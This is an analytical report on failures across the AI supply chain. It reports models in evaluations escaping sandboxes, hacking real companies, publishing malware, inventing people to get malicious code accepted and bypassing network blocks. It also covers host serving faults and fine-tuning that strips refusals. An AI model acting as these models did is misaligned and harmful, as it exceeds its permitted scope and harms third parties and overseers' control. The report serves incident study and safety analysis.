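In July, Anthropic judged the incidents to be closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, the match between a model's behaviour and its developer's intentions. The models had been told that they had no internet access and had treated what they found as simulated. Anthropic withdrew this judgement in September, writing that it had relied too heavily on the models' stated beliefs. It now also blames biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify carrying on, and recklessness, a willingness to risk harm to finish a task.

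The strongest evidence concerns Mythos 5, which published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed. Anthropic showed the results of the model's actions one at a time to fresh copies of it. The copies judged 79 per cent of the results to be signs of a real system, whereas the model had clearly done so for only 1 per cent during the run. Anthropic also replayed a point just before the model committed to its plan, adding evidence that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model said the target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 per cent, but the share in which it continued to act outside the simulation stayed at about 45 per cent. It gave up its original route only after an unambiguous statement that the system was on the public internet.

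Claude Opus 4.7, which attacked the company with the matching name, made a different mistake. It recognised that the company was real but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. In replays, it acted against the company about 69 per cent of the time. Evidence that the company was real hardly changed this figure, but a notice on the company's system forbidding access reduced it to about 23 per cent, and a direct instruction to zero. Clearly stating what Opus 4.7 was permitted to do would therefore have helped it much more than a correct statement about the internet.

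The internal research model stopped when it recognised a real company, and in July Anthropic cited this as a possible sign that newer models behave better. But when Anthropic replayed that moment, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5 per cent of the time, so the original outcome may have been luck.

Irregular takes the opposite view, writing that its main incident shows nothing notable about any particular model, because most leading models could easily have broken into the site. That is a fair point about ability, but models differ in how often they hold back. When Anthropic placed several models at the point where Opus 4.7 first found the real company, Opus 4.7 held back in about 17 per cent of replays and the newer Mythos 5.1 in about 82 per cent.

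These experiments are limited because the replays begin partway through a run, other AI models graded most of the results, and Anthropic was investigating its own product. However, Anthropic's new explanation is less favourable to its models than the first, which makes it more believable. Both explanations can be true, because isolating the network, which is the easier fix, would have prevented all of Anthropic's breaches, and a more careful model would have prevented some.

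METR's independent review could test these conclusions. Anthropic's first agreement with METR runs for eight weeks and can be extended. CNA reports that six METR employees have access comparable to that of Anthropic's risk staff, and that METR can publish without prior approval, apart from limited redactions. METR does not appear to have published its findings on the breaches yet. Its 5 November report on Anthropic covers the use of AI to speed up research and is separate from the breach inquiry, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*.

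The terms Anthropic describes cover its own transcripts and employees but do not mention Irregular's records, which METR would need to establish what the two companies agreed. METR also runs its own tests, and METR (2026) reported that an initial scan of them found no evidence of agents hacking third parties. METR's experience should help it judge what a careful evaluator would have done, but it also has a stake in any new rules for evaluators.

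### When the connection was open on purpose

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar incident between 25 and 28 July 2026. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI had deliberately given the models internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. It ran one challenge 122 times with seven models on two simulated networks. In 10 of those runs, the models took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to persuade the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI has found no resulting harm, so this was a near miss.

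Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (21 per cent). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in 1 of its 35 runs (3 per cent). These rates are far higher than Irregular's, but the two organisations counted different things. AISI included lesser actions, such as opening accounts with outside services, and calculated its rates from runs of a single challenge.

AISI's case shows that a mistake-proof way to block internet access would not remove every cause, because some tests need that access. The models had a difficult task, and in some runs an error in the prompt made it appear unsolvable within the rules. OpenAI adds that the prompt named the networks in scope and several systems out of scope, but did not explain how the models could use the internet. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. It had accepted the risk of internet access with earlier models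 and was too slow to reconsider as models improved.

The cases differed mainly in how quickly the breaches were detected. Three days after the actions began, AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving its systems, and staff contained the activity within about an hour. AISI ran the test on its own machines, so the people who saw the traffic could also stop the models. In Anthropic's tests, Irregular built the network and Anthropic ran the model, and the January breach went unnoticed for about seven months.

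AISI's test also produced an unplanned handoff, in which GPT-5.6 Sol found and used an access token that another developer's model had left in public. A supply chain map would connect the two developers in this case only through their shared evaluator.

In August, the US research firm Frontier Security reported that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, had also escaped from a test environment. According to Bloomberg's *China’s top AI model evaded testing environment, researchers say*, Kimi K3 did not try to break into any company. StartupCafe's *Un model de inteligență artificială chinezesc a scăpat dintr-un mediu de testare* reports that the environment blocked some kinds of web traffic but had a configuration fault, and that the model used programming tools to get round the block. This differs from the Claude cases, in which the models found an open connection.

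Business Standard's *Chinese startup Moonshot's AI model escapes testing sandbox* describes the environment as developed by AISI, but that doesn't establish who configured it for this test. If one organisation built it and another configured it, an investigator would need to ask what the builder had told the other about safe settings.

### What each theory explains

Turner's theory best explains why the fault lasted so long. Anthropic writes that a test containing only fictional companies can seem low-risk because nothing in it is real, and accepted beliefs of this kind make warnings look harmless. The January model's repeated attempts to give up were in a transcript that Anthropic didn't examine until August. Anthropic's work on other security risks also resembled Turner's decoy. In April, the company began a company-wide effort to protect itself against attackers and moved about 150 product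 engineers to security, reliability and privacy. By its own account, it overlooked evaluations in this work, especially those run in other companies' environments.

Perrow's theory fits in part. A target that shut down, an incorrect prompt and an open connection combined in a way nobody had planned. But the coupling was looser than it looks, because Mythos 5 reached the internet at about its 30th action and didn't publish its package until about its 1,400th. A person watching the run would have had plenty of time to stop it. High-reliability research draws attention to the fact that nobody was watching, and to the exit command that failed when a model tried to use it.

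Rasmussen's theory accounts for the deadlines and how each company relied on the other's precautions. But to show a drift towards danger, an investigator would need records of checks becoming shorter or less frequent, and neither company has published any. Milch and Laumann's findings on unclear roles and weak quality control between companies apply more directly, because both companies could have checked the connection and neither did.

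STAMP covers the most causes. Anthropic, Irregular and the models all acted on false beliefs, and the feedback that could have corrected them was missing or unread. It is unclear whether this was purely an unsafe interaction between working parts, because the question about the misunderstanding is unresolved. If Irregular intended to close the connection but set the control incorrectly, a component failed.

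A false belief does not fully explain Mythos 5's behaviour, because stronger evidence changed what it said but not what it did. An investigator would also have to include a higher control loop in the analysis, in which Anthropic trains a model and learns from tests how it behaves. Anthropic's tests had never included a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no solution within its scope. Anthropic had also trained two versions of Mythos 5, only one of them with exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible. It chose the version without these exercises because employees found it much more usable and it did only slightly worse on alignment tests. Anthropic now considers leaving the exercises out a mistake.

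## Failures between compute providers, model hosts and developers

In the test breaches, each developer was testing its own model, but in everyday use a model is often run by a different organisation from the one that trained it. A trained model is a file of numbers called weights, and it can't answer anything until somebody loads it onto chips and runs it with serving software. Moonshot and some other developers publish their weights so that any host can do this. Anthropic keeps its weights private but relies on other companies' chips and compilers. Either way, users can get worse answers than the developer intended even when the weights are correct and every machine is running.

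### Why the same weights give different answers

*Ventor-QTest* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes a hosted model as a combination of model family, version, numerical precision, text-generation settings and interface behaviour. Published weights determine only the family and version. In *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers*, the programmer Willison (2025) complains that developers usually supply, at best, loose instructions for the rest, and only for a single platform.

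A router sends each request to one of many servers. Software on that server then applies the chat template, a small program that joins the standing instructions, earlier messages and new question into one text, with markers showing who is speaking. The chips calculate a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the software picks one of these tokens. If the output includes a tool call, which is a request to run a function such as a web search, a parser has to recognise it and pass it on.

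Numerical precision can change a model's answer. The common 16-bit format bf16 can represent numbers near 0.41 only in steps of about 0.002. Suppose a medical chatbot's model gives a probability of 0.4102 to "Are", which would begin a question about other medicines, and 0.4098 to "Adults", which would begin a dose. In bf16, both round to the same number, so either could rank first, whereas a 32-bit format keeps "Are" ahead. Each token depends on those before it, so the whole answer can change. Hosts may also quantize the weights, which means storing them in only 8 or 4 bits to save memory. The compiler, which translates the model's code into instructions for a particular chip, can change the precision of some steps too.

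A host's settings can affect a model's performance more than rounding does. In August 2025, the testing company Artificial Analysis gave a mathematics test to OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b at different hosts. Willison reports that the model scored 93.3 per cent at six hosts, 80 per cent at Microsoft's Azure and 36.7 per cent at CompactifAI, which compresses its models heavily. Azure's older serving software did not apply the reasoning effort setting, so customers who requested high effort got medium. After Microsoft updated the software, Azure also scored 93.3 per cent.

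Hosts of the same model can produce different results even when none has a fault. *DiFR* (2025) compared five public hosts of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, with reference copies and found that the results varied substantially. Heavy quantization could explain this, but so could harmless differences in chat templates.

### How a missing marker stopped tool calls

Moonshot designed its Kimi K2 model to use tools. In vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, an engineer describes running the model on vLLM, free serving software that many hosts use. A test of 4,000 requests produced 1,286 valid tool calls on Moonshot's own service, but only 218 on the engineer's copy.

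1. An app sends a user's question, with a list of tools that the model may use.
2. vLLM passes the conversation to the chat template that Moonshot published with the weights.
3. The template should add a marker that opens the assistant's turn, but it does so only if it receives a particular setting.
4. As a security measure, vLLM passes on only settings that the template's code names explicitly. Moonshot's code accepted this one through a catch-all for extra settings, so vLLM dropped it without reporting an error.
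5. The text that reaches the model ends straight after the user's question.
6. The model continues the text instead of replying to it, and usually makes no tool call.
7. vLLM labels the response as having finished normally, and the app receives ordinary prose.

Each part worked, but the way they interacted caused the fault, as in the loss of the Mars Polar Lander. The engineer found the fault by assembling the full text by hand and sending it to the model through a simpler interface, which made most of the failures disappear.

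Two smaller mismatches remained. vLLM converted empty messages into a list, and the template copied the list's code into the text. When earlier messages contained tool labels in the wrong format, the model sometimes imitated them, and vLLM's parser rejected the result. Moonshot's own service corrected such labels before they reached the model and prevented calls to tools that weren't listed in the request. Hosts that downloaded the weights received neither safeguard.

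Moonshot corrected the template, and the engineer proposed changes to vLLM. The copy then produced about 1,000 valid tool calls, but more than 300 others still failed, some because they called tools that weren't available.

### Moonshot's comparison of outside hosts

Moonshot AI's *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025) acknowledges that Kimi K2 performs inconsistently across hosts and that customers have no easy way to check this. In response, Moonshot released a public test. According to EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, a guide to running it, the test sends the same conversations to an outside host and compares the tool calls with those from Moonshot's service. It measures, among other things, whether the host's copy makes calls on the same requests and whether the calls are valid.

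The test is meant to help customers put accuracy ahead of speed and cost, according to SourcePulse's project summary, *K2-Vendor-Verifier by MoonshotAI*. The vLLM engineer used the same test and at first got 218 valid tool calls, against Moonshot's 1,286, which is one measure of how much worse a copy of the model can perform.

Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, published with its Kimi K2.6 model, traces a significant share of the odd test scores to wrong settings for generating text. Moonshot therefore fixed the values of two of these settings on its own service. When it tested outside hosts, it found widespread differences from its own service. It now works with the maintainers of vLLM and similar software, and lets hosts test new models before release. Its checks cover settings, images, long answers, tool calls and programming. A full run took about 15 hours on two servers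 with eight chips each, which a large host can easily afford but a small customer probably can't.

At least one host, Groq, made changes after customers complained. In the forum thread *Groq kimi k2 tool call issues*, Groq says it has released several fixes, but a customer still reports errors. In another thread, *Moonshotai/kimi-k2-instruct-0905 errors with tool calls*, Groq says its parser now checks more thoroughly for failed tool calls and returns an error. This doesn't prevent the failures, but it lets the customer's app detect them and try again.

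OpenRouter has wider evidence because it passes customers' requests to many hosts. *Provider Variance* (Clark, 2025) reports that hosts usually improve in the weeks after a model's release, but that tool calls differ between hosts much more than standard tests suggest. Clark also writes that no host is believed to have lowered quality on purpose, though OpenRouter depends on these hosts for its business and so has a reason to judge them generously. Still, it planned to stop sending requests to hosts whose results fell outside an acceptable range. It later introduced a system, described in *Auto Exacto*, that sorts hosts by speed, tool-call records and regular tests.

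Moonshot sells access to its own models, so it benefits when other hosts look worse. Its test of other hosts also treats its own service as correct. In *Tool Calling Specification Violation on Moonshot API*, an outside developer reports that Moonshot's service rejects some tool definitions that the relevant standard allows. This is one person's complaint, but it shows how a host could differ from Moonshot by following the standard more closely.

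### Audits in 2026

Wu and colleagues at the Chinese technology company Tencent audited six outside hosts of a DeepSeek model. They sent each host the same 12 prompts many times and compared each answer's frequency with its probability on DeepSeek's own service. Their score is based on the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the sum of *q* × ln(*q*/*p*) over all answers, where *q* is an answer's frequency at the host and *p* is its probability on DeepSeek's service. The divergence is 0 if the two match for every answer, and 0.13 if DeepSeek's service answers yes and no equally often but a host answers yes three times out of four.

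DeepSeek's own service scored almost exactly 0 when compared with itself. The six outside hosts scored between 0.12 and 0.57, and each differed from DeepSeek's service by more than chance would explain. But Wu and colleagues stress that the cause can't be identified from text alone, and could be lower precision, different software or another version of the model. Different answers aren't necessarily worse, and the scores had little connection with accuracy on a set of difficult science questions.

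Success on long tasks may be more sensitive to variation in a host's behaviour from run to run. At DigitalOcean, the host that varied most, the model completed 82.6 per cent of the programming tasks that exposed it least to this variation and 13.6 per cent of those that exposed it most. Long tasks are often harder anyway, so much of this difference may be unrelated to the host.

*Forty Questions* (2026) describes a service sold as Kimi K2.5 whose one-word answers matched those of the older Kimi K2. The service used no reasoning, whereas other hosts' copies of K2.5 reasoned on every call. When the researchers turned off reasoning at the other hosts, the three copies that gave one-word answers also matched Kimi K2. The host could therefore have either turned off reasoning or supplied the older model. Another service, sold as Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, appears to have run a different laboratory's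 model. If a host knowingly substitutes another model, it is deceiving its customers, and the failure is not an accident.

### Three faults at Anthropic in 2025

Anthropic runs Claude on chips from Amazon, NVIDIA and Google. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) explains why some users received worse answers in August and early September.

The first fault began on 5 August, when Anthropic's routing started sending about 0.8 per cent of requests for its Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for much longer texts. A routine change on 29 August to how Anthropic spread work among its servers increased that share, which peaked at 16 per cent during one hour on 31 August. About 30 per cent of active users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted during the period. Follow-up messages usually went to the same server, so a few users had repeated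 trouble. On Amazon's cloud service, the share of misrouted requests never exceeded 0.18 per cent.

The second fault was a wrong setting that Anthropic introduced on 25 August on servers with Google's TPU chips. It occasionally gave high probabilities to tokens that made no sense, so Thai characters could appear in an English answer. Anthropic reversed the change on 2 September.

Only the third fault lay in a supplier's component, the compiler for TPU chips. The trouble had started earlier, with a rounding mismatch. Anthropic's models calculated probabilities in bf16, but the compiler moved some steps to 32 bits to save time. Two steps could then give different results for which token was most probable, and that token could be dropped from consideration. The compiler was working as intended when it changed the precision, because a setting that allowed this was on by default.

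Anthropic's engineers added a workaround in December 2024. In late August 2025, they rewrote the code and removed the workaround, believing they had solved the problem. Removing it exposed a bug in a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens, which sometimes returned completely wrong results. The bug appeared only when the chips processed certain numbers of requests together, and turning on debugging tools could make it appear or disappear. It affected Haiku 3.5 and may have affected two other models. Anthropic replaced the shortcut with an exact method and worked with the compiler's engineers on a fix. Anthropic does not report what share of requests the second or third fault affected.

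Anthropic's usual tests missed all three faults, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. The tests also gave variable results, so a small decline was hard to distinguish from chance. In mid-August, there was a 45 per cent chance that 100 unrelated requests to Sonnet 4 would all reach the right servers. Users' complaints could have helped, but the symptoms differed between platforms, and privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't reported. Anthropic also had no clear way to connect complaints with recent changes. On 12 September, more than five weeks after the first fault began, Anthropic announced in *Model output quality* (2025), a series of public notices, that it had found the causes.

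Anthropic now plans to test the live service continuously. This should catch misrouting that tests on a separate set of servers would miss.

### Microsoft's record of cloud incidents

In *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025) used Microsoft's internal database to study how common such faults are. They collected hundreds of thousands of incidents from June 2020 to February 2024, then classified a smaller set of serious ones that had detailed explanations. Two researchers assigned the categories separately and agreed closely. Microsoft's policy prevented the team from publishing exact numbers.

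| Main symptom | Share | Root cause | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow or failing service | 49.8% | Infrastructure, such as faulty chips | 27.2% |
| Failed deployment of a model or resource | 35.7% | Configuration | 24.5% |
| Poor or invalid answers | 10.7% | Software bugs | 21.5% |
| Faulty content filter | 3.8% | Incorrect use by customers | 14.1% |
| | | Operating errors by staff | 12.7% |

Chen and colleagues don't count how many faults crossed a company boundary. Their closest figure is 14.1 per cent for incorrect use by customers, although some customers may be other teams at Microsoft. Outside partners or customers carried out the fix in 10.0 per cent of incidents. The two groups may overlap, so adding the percentages would be misleading. A worn-out chip or a faulty outside software library might also involve a supplier, but the categories don't show this.

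The evidence on failures that cross team boundaries is slightly clearer. Bugs that required changes to several services caused 6.3 per cent of the serious incidents. In the larger set, staff reassigned 14.3 per cent of human-reported incidents to another team, compared with about 9 per cent of those detected by automatic monitors. However, reassignment may only mean that the incident first went to the wrong team.

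People, including customers, were the first to report 38.3 per cent of incidents in Microsoft's generative AI services, but only 13.7 per cent in its other cloud services. Nearly half of the AI services were still in development or preview, which may explain part of the difference. The figures are also more than two years old, and monitoring may have improved since.

### Outages and silent faults

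An outage produces an error or a long wait, so the customer knows about it and can try another host. With a silent fault, the service returns an answer that looks normal. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, software ignored an error during deployment, and an invalid model kept answering requests. Their sample probably underrepresents silent faults, because it includes only incidents that someone noticed and rated as serious.

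| Fault | Who could detect it | Who bore the effects |
|---|---|---|
| Azure's ignored reasoning setting | Microsoft, or an outsider comparing hosts | Customers who got less reasoning than they had requested |
| Kimi K2's missing marker | A host or customer with Moonshot's results for comparison | The host's customers, and Moonshot if they blamed the model |
| Anthropic's misrouting | Anthropic, by checking which servers received the requests | Sonnet 4 users, especially those repeatedly sent to the wrong server |
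| Anthropic's stray characters | Anyone who received them | Users of Sonnet 4 and two Opus models |
| The compiler bug | Anthropic, with help from the compiler's engineers | Haiku 3.5 users, and possibly others |
| Microsoft's faulty content filters | Microsoft by testing, or users whose valid requests it blocked | Those users, and anyone harmed by content that got through |
| Differences between hosts in 2026 | An auditor with a trusted copy, though only the host could confirm the cause | The hosts' customers |

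Lost safeguards are particularly hard to notice. Users who ask for dangerous instructions and get them have little reason to complain, unlike users whose harmless requests are blocked. Suppose a host's template drops the developer's standing instruction to ask about other medicines before recommending a dose. The chatbot would still answer fluently and could score well in mathematics, and the developer would never see the conversations. The host could also pass every check that Moonshot lists for outside hosts, because none of them tests whether a model still refuses dangerous requests or follows safety instructions.

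## Failures between model developers and fine-tuners

A host can lose a safeguard even with the right weights, but a fine-tuner changes the weights themselves, so a host that makes no mistakes may still run a model that its developer never tested. In the hospital case, further training made the model stop asking patients about their other medicines. Researchers have mostly studied the refusal of harmful requests instead, because refusals are easy to count before and after training.

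### What the fine-tuner receives

Some companies download published weights and train them on their own machines. Others pay for a training service. The customer uploads examples, and the developer trains the model, keeps the weights and sells access to the result. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) used OpenAI's service, where the only training setting available was the number of passes through the examples.

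With either arrangement, the fine-tuner usually gets a licence or terms of service and a description of the model with some test results. It rarely gets the original training data, the developer's full set of test questions, or the reasons for particular safeguards. *Efficiency vs. Alignment* (Taraghi, Pequignot and colleagues, 2025) compared what four developers had published about safety training. Meta described two stages for Llama 3, with examples meant to increase refusals of unsafe requests and reduce refusals of borderline ones. Alibaba listed safety among the criteria for Qwen's training data. Google's report on Gemma described no specific safety training, and Mistral stated that its model had no moderation mechanism.

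Taraghi and colleagues then put 330 harmful requests to each original model. Llama responded safely to 94 per cent, Gemma to 92, Qwen to 84 and Mistral to 55. Mistral's warning was accurate, but a fine-tuner who took Google's silence to mean that Gemma had weak safeguards would have been wrong.

The reason for a safeguard can matter as much as its test score. Suppose the developer in the hospital case had trained its model to ask about other medicines after it recommended dangerous doses to testers. The software firm would have received a model with this behaviour without knowing the reason for it. One sentence of explanation from the developer would have given the firm cause to check that fine-tuning had not removed the behaviour.

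### How new examples change old behaviour

During fine-tuning, software looks for a change Δ to the original weights θ that makes the example answers more probable. Qi and colleagues write this as reducing the sum

−Σ ln p(aᵢ | sᵢ, uᵢ; θ + Δ),

where *u* is the user's message in each example, *s* the standing instructions that accompany it, and *a* the answer the model should learn. An example answer with a probability of 0.2 adds 1.61 to the sum, and one with a probability of 0.5 adds only 0.69.

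Fine-tuning scores the model only on the training examples. All 20,000 of the pharmacists' questions included a medicine list, so a model that no longer asked for a missing list could score just as well as one that still did. The same weights produce the answers to questions with and without a list, so a change that improves one kind of answer can make the other worse.

To reduce computing costs, many fine-tuners use a method called LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. For a layer with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million weights, a typical addition is the product of two narrow matrices that together contain 131,072 numbers, less than 1 per cent of the layer's total. The old behaviour can still disappear, because the model calculates its answers from the original weights and the addition together.

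Researchers disagree about why refusals are so easy to lose. Qi and colleagues suggest that the model forgets its earlier safety training, or that learning to be more helpful conflicts with learning to refuse. *Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) cites research suggesting that safety training mainly affects the first few words of an answer, so refusals would depend on a small part of what the model has learned.

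### From the first warnings to later tests

In 2023, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat on Alpaca, a widely used collection of ordinary instructions and answers. They gave each model 330 harmful requests before and after fine-tuning, and GPT-4 graded the answers from 1 to 5. The share of answers with the worst grade rose from 5.5 to 31.8 per cent for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3 to 16.1 per cent for Llama. Two other harmless datasets raised this share by 11.5 to 19.4 percentage points. Requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning were consistently among the worst affected, so a company that retested only for hate speech could have missed much of the damage.

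Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, found that training on a narrow task could have much broader effects. Models trained to write insecure code without warning the user also gave harmful advice on subjects unrelated to programming. This training data was not harmless, but a company could collect insecure code without noticing the flaws.

*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that the damage from narrow fine-tuning varies from question to question. The original model's internal activity on a question helped predict how well the fine-tuned model would answer it. If this holds more widely, a developer could tell fine-tuners which questions to retest first. Changing the training schedule was less promising, because Zhang and colleagues found no strong case in which this let a model learn the narrow task equally well and behave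 better elsewhere.

Later tests with harmless data have found smaller losses on average. Taraghi and colleagues trained their four models on ordinary conversations, using LoRA and three other methods that train only a small number of values. Across 235 usable results, the average safety score fell by 2.58 points out of 100, which was not statistically significant. Only Gemma's score fell significantly. Individual results differed widely, with Mistral's varying most. LoRA preserved safety better than P-Tuning, a method that trains an artificial prompt placed before each message. Scores for fraud, privacy, adult content and child abuse content fell on average, while those for malware rose.

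*Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) tested the version of each model that was best at its new task, which is the one a company would probably choose. Each chosen version received 1,840 unsafe questions, and another AI model judged the answers. The table gives the percentage judged harmful.

| Training task | Llama 1B | Llama 8B | Qwen 4B | Qwen 8B |
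|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 9.4 | 5.1 | 27.0 | 6.8 |
| School mathematics | 11.2 | 6.9 | 8.5 | 7.0 |
| Science questions with reasoning | 10.8 | 3.6 | 14.2 | 5.7 |
| Multiple-choice science questions | 10.7 | 6.5 | 48.7 | 35.8 |
| Yes-or-no reading questions | 17.1 | 7.8 | 5.2 | 7.1 |

The smallest model became less safe on every task. The two 8B models mostly stayed within three points of where they started, and the 4B model, which began with the weakest safeguards, usually improved.

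The two highest figures are misleading. After training on multiple-choice questions, the Qwen models often responded to a harmful request with a single letter. The judge marked many of these answers as unsafe, although they contained no harmful information. The models had lost the ability to hold a conversation, which is a serious fault in a chatbot but needs a different repair.

### Fine-tuned models that people actually share

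Models fine-tuned in a laboratory may differ from those that companies find online. Han and Takahashi tested fine-tuned models published on Hugging Face and compared each with its original. On a 100-point safety scale, the eight Llama models scored an average of 4.9 points lower than their originals, while the four Qwen models scored 0.7 points higher.

The average for the eight Llama models includes Meta's earlier model from before instruction training. Nobody had removed that model's safeguards by fine-tuning it. Without it, the average loss is about 3.1 points, most of which comes from a single model. The sample also includes models that people had deliberately made less safe, and Han and Takahashi favoured well-documented models.

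The Qwen models also refused many more harmless requests, which makes their result less reassuring. Their average score for accepting such requests fell by 20.1 points. One model gained 18.5 points for safety but lost 29.7 for accepting harmless requests. A company that measured only safety would have called this an improvement, even though its customers would have struggled to get ordinary questions answered.

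These results do not show that newer models resist the damage Qi and colleagues found, because the later studies used different models, training methods and judges. Most of the models also had 8 billion weights or fewer, far fewer than the leading commercial systems have. The evidence supports testing every fine-tuned model, because the average result is a poor guide to any particular one.

### What derived models' documents leave out

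*Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) defines a derived model as one made by training another model's weights further, compressing them or merging them with those of other models. The publisher of a derived model normally writes a model card, a web page that describes the model.

The model card of a derived model can be short if it links to the parent model's card. But the parent's test results are for the original weights, and a reader could easily assume that they also apply to the derived model.

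In *Model Hubs and Beyond* (2025), about 74 per cent of the models studied came with no information about evaluation, and nearly 68 per cent with none about training data. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found evaluation metrics in more than 90 of 100 model cards, but also found that safety-critical information was often missing. The studies used different samples, which may explain why their evaluation figures differ.

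In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face and found almost no relation between downloads and the amount of safety documentation. About 75 per cent of the models had some safety-specific information, but it was often a general warning that the model might produce harmful content, without an explanation of how the model had been tested. Developers also rarely disclosed in a standard form whether another model had generated training data or feedback, so fine-tuners usually can't tell where a model's refusal behaviour came from.

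Chae and colleagues counted an acceptable use policy for only 21.2 per cent of the 500 models. They left out the policy that Alibaba publishes for Qwen because neither the model cards nor the licences mention it. Including Qwen would nearly double the figure, but a company that relied on the model card wouldn't know the policy existed.

### How licence terms disappear

Some licences carry safety information through restrictions on use. Google's Gemma licence, for example, restricts certain uses and requires anyone who passes on a derived model to include a copy of the terms. But *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), a study of about two million models on Hugging Face, found that when a derived model's licence differs from Gemma's, the new licence is most often Apache 2.0 or MIT, which contain no such restrictions.

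In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) followed 6,999 models into software projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They compared the licences at each end of 362,424 links between models and projects, and classed 35.5 per cent of the links as violations. Licences written specifically for machine learning were kept least often, with only 0.4 per cent of links from models with such licences leading to a project with the same type of licence.

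The violation rate depends heavily on the rules for deciding which licences are compatible. It was 3.2 per cent under the European Commission's rules, 1.1 per cent under those from an earlier study, and about a third under Jewitt and colleagues' own. They argue that the other rules miss the restrictions in machine-learning licences, which is a good reason to prefer theirs. But a project may use a different licence for its own code if it also includes the model's terms, and a project that only downloads a model when it runs may not be redistributing it at all. The highest figure is therefore better evidence that later users can no longer see the restrictions than that a third of these projects broke the law.

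Licence terms that are lost along the supply chain can contribute to an accident when they contain a warning. Suppose the original model's licence had forbidden advice on doses unless a clinician checked it. If the software firm's contract with the hospital had omitted this condition, the hospital's doctors would never have learned that the developer considered the check necessary. Jewitt and colleagues estimate that choosing a compatible licence would resolve 86.4 per cent of the licence conflicts between models and projects, which suggests that much of the loss is avoidable.

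### Rerunning a test after the handoff

Vishnubhotla and colleagues' results show what a tutoring company would need to check if it downloaded the 8B Llama model and trained it on school mathematics.

1. **Start with the original result.** The original model gave harmful answers to 5.1 per cent of the 1,840 unsafe questions, or about 94.
2. **Measure what the training achieved.** Correct answers to the mathematics problems rose from 46 to 68 per cent. This is the result the company wanted, and a hurried team might stop here.
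3. **Put the unsafe questions to the changed model, with the same settings and judge.** It gave harmful answers to 6.9 per cent, or about 128.
4. **Separate the results by source.** The questions came from several published tests. On one of them the changed model was safer than the original, and on another it was less safe, so the choice of test could reverse the company's conclusion.
5. **Read some of the answers.** This would reveal whether the judge had mistaken nonsense for danger.
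6. **Add questions from the product's real users.** A pupil might mention self-harm halfway through an algebra problem, which a standard test may not cover.

With only 330 questions, the same rates would give about 17 harmful answers before training and 23 after, a difference that chance could easily produce. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) tested 150 versions of fine-tuned models and found that scores also changed with the random starting point of the training and the amount of randomness in the answers. The company should therefore repeat both the training and the test before trusting a small difference.

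If the loss is real, the company can try to repair the model. Vishnubhotla and colleagues tested SafeLoRA, which adjusts the fine-tuner's changes using the difference between the model's weights before and after its original alignment training. For the mathematics model, this reduced harmful answers to 3.2 per cent and lowered accuracy by less than one point. For the same model trained on science questions with reasoning, the most accurate SafeLoRA version was less accurate and more harmful than the version fine-tuned without it. SafeLoRA also requires the weights from before and after alignment training, so a fine-tuner can use it only if the developer has released both sets.

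Han and Takahashi offer a small patch that a company can apply without further training. They build it from a pattern in the original model's internal activity that separates harmful from harmless requests, and use the same patch for all models derived from that original. The patch raised the Llama models' average safety score by about 8.5 points, more than they had lost. The Qwen models' safety gains came with a larger increase in refusals of harmless requests or a larger loss of general ability. The test questions came from the same collections as those used to make the patch, so the patch may work less well on unfamiliar questions.

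The remaining question is who should run the tests.

| Organisation | Access to the changed model | Access to the developer's tests | Other useful knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer that published its weights | Only if the fine-tuner shares the model | Full | Why it added each safeguard |
| Developer that runs a training service | Full | Full | The safeguards' purpose and the customer's examples |
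| Fine-tuner | Full, or through the service | Usually only the public ones | The examples and the intended product |
| Evaluator | Only if someone provides it | Its own tests | How the original model performed |
| Deployer | Through the product | Rarely any | What users really ask |

A developer that runs a training service is in the best position to repeat the general tests. When the weights are public, the fine-tuner has to repeat them, and needs the developer's test questions or a good substitute. Neither can fully replace the deployer, which sees the messages that reach the product. In the hospital case, the laboratory that had tested the original model could have repeated its tests on the software firm's version, but nobody asked it to.

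### Restricting fine-tuning or keeping it open

Developers have a strong reason to restrict fine-tuning. Qi and colleagues showed that fine-tuning on very little deliberately harmful data could remove most of a model's refusals. *Learning to Stay Safe* (2026) proposes a training method meant to limit how much safety a model loses during fine-tuning, but a developer that publishes its weights can't make anyone use the method. Chae and colleagues note that once the weights are public, the developer usually has no practical way to monitor or correct what others do with them. It also can't recall a faulty copy.

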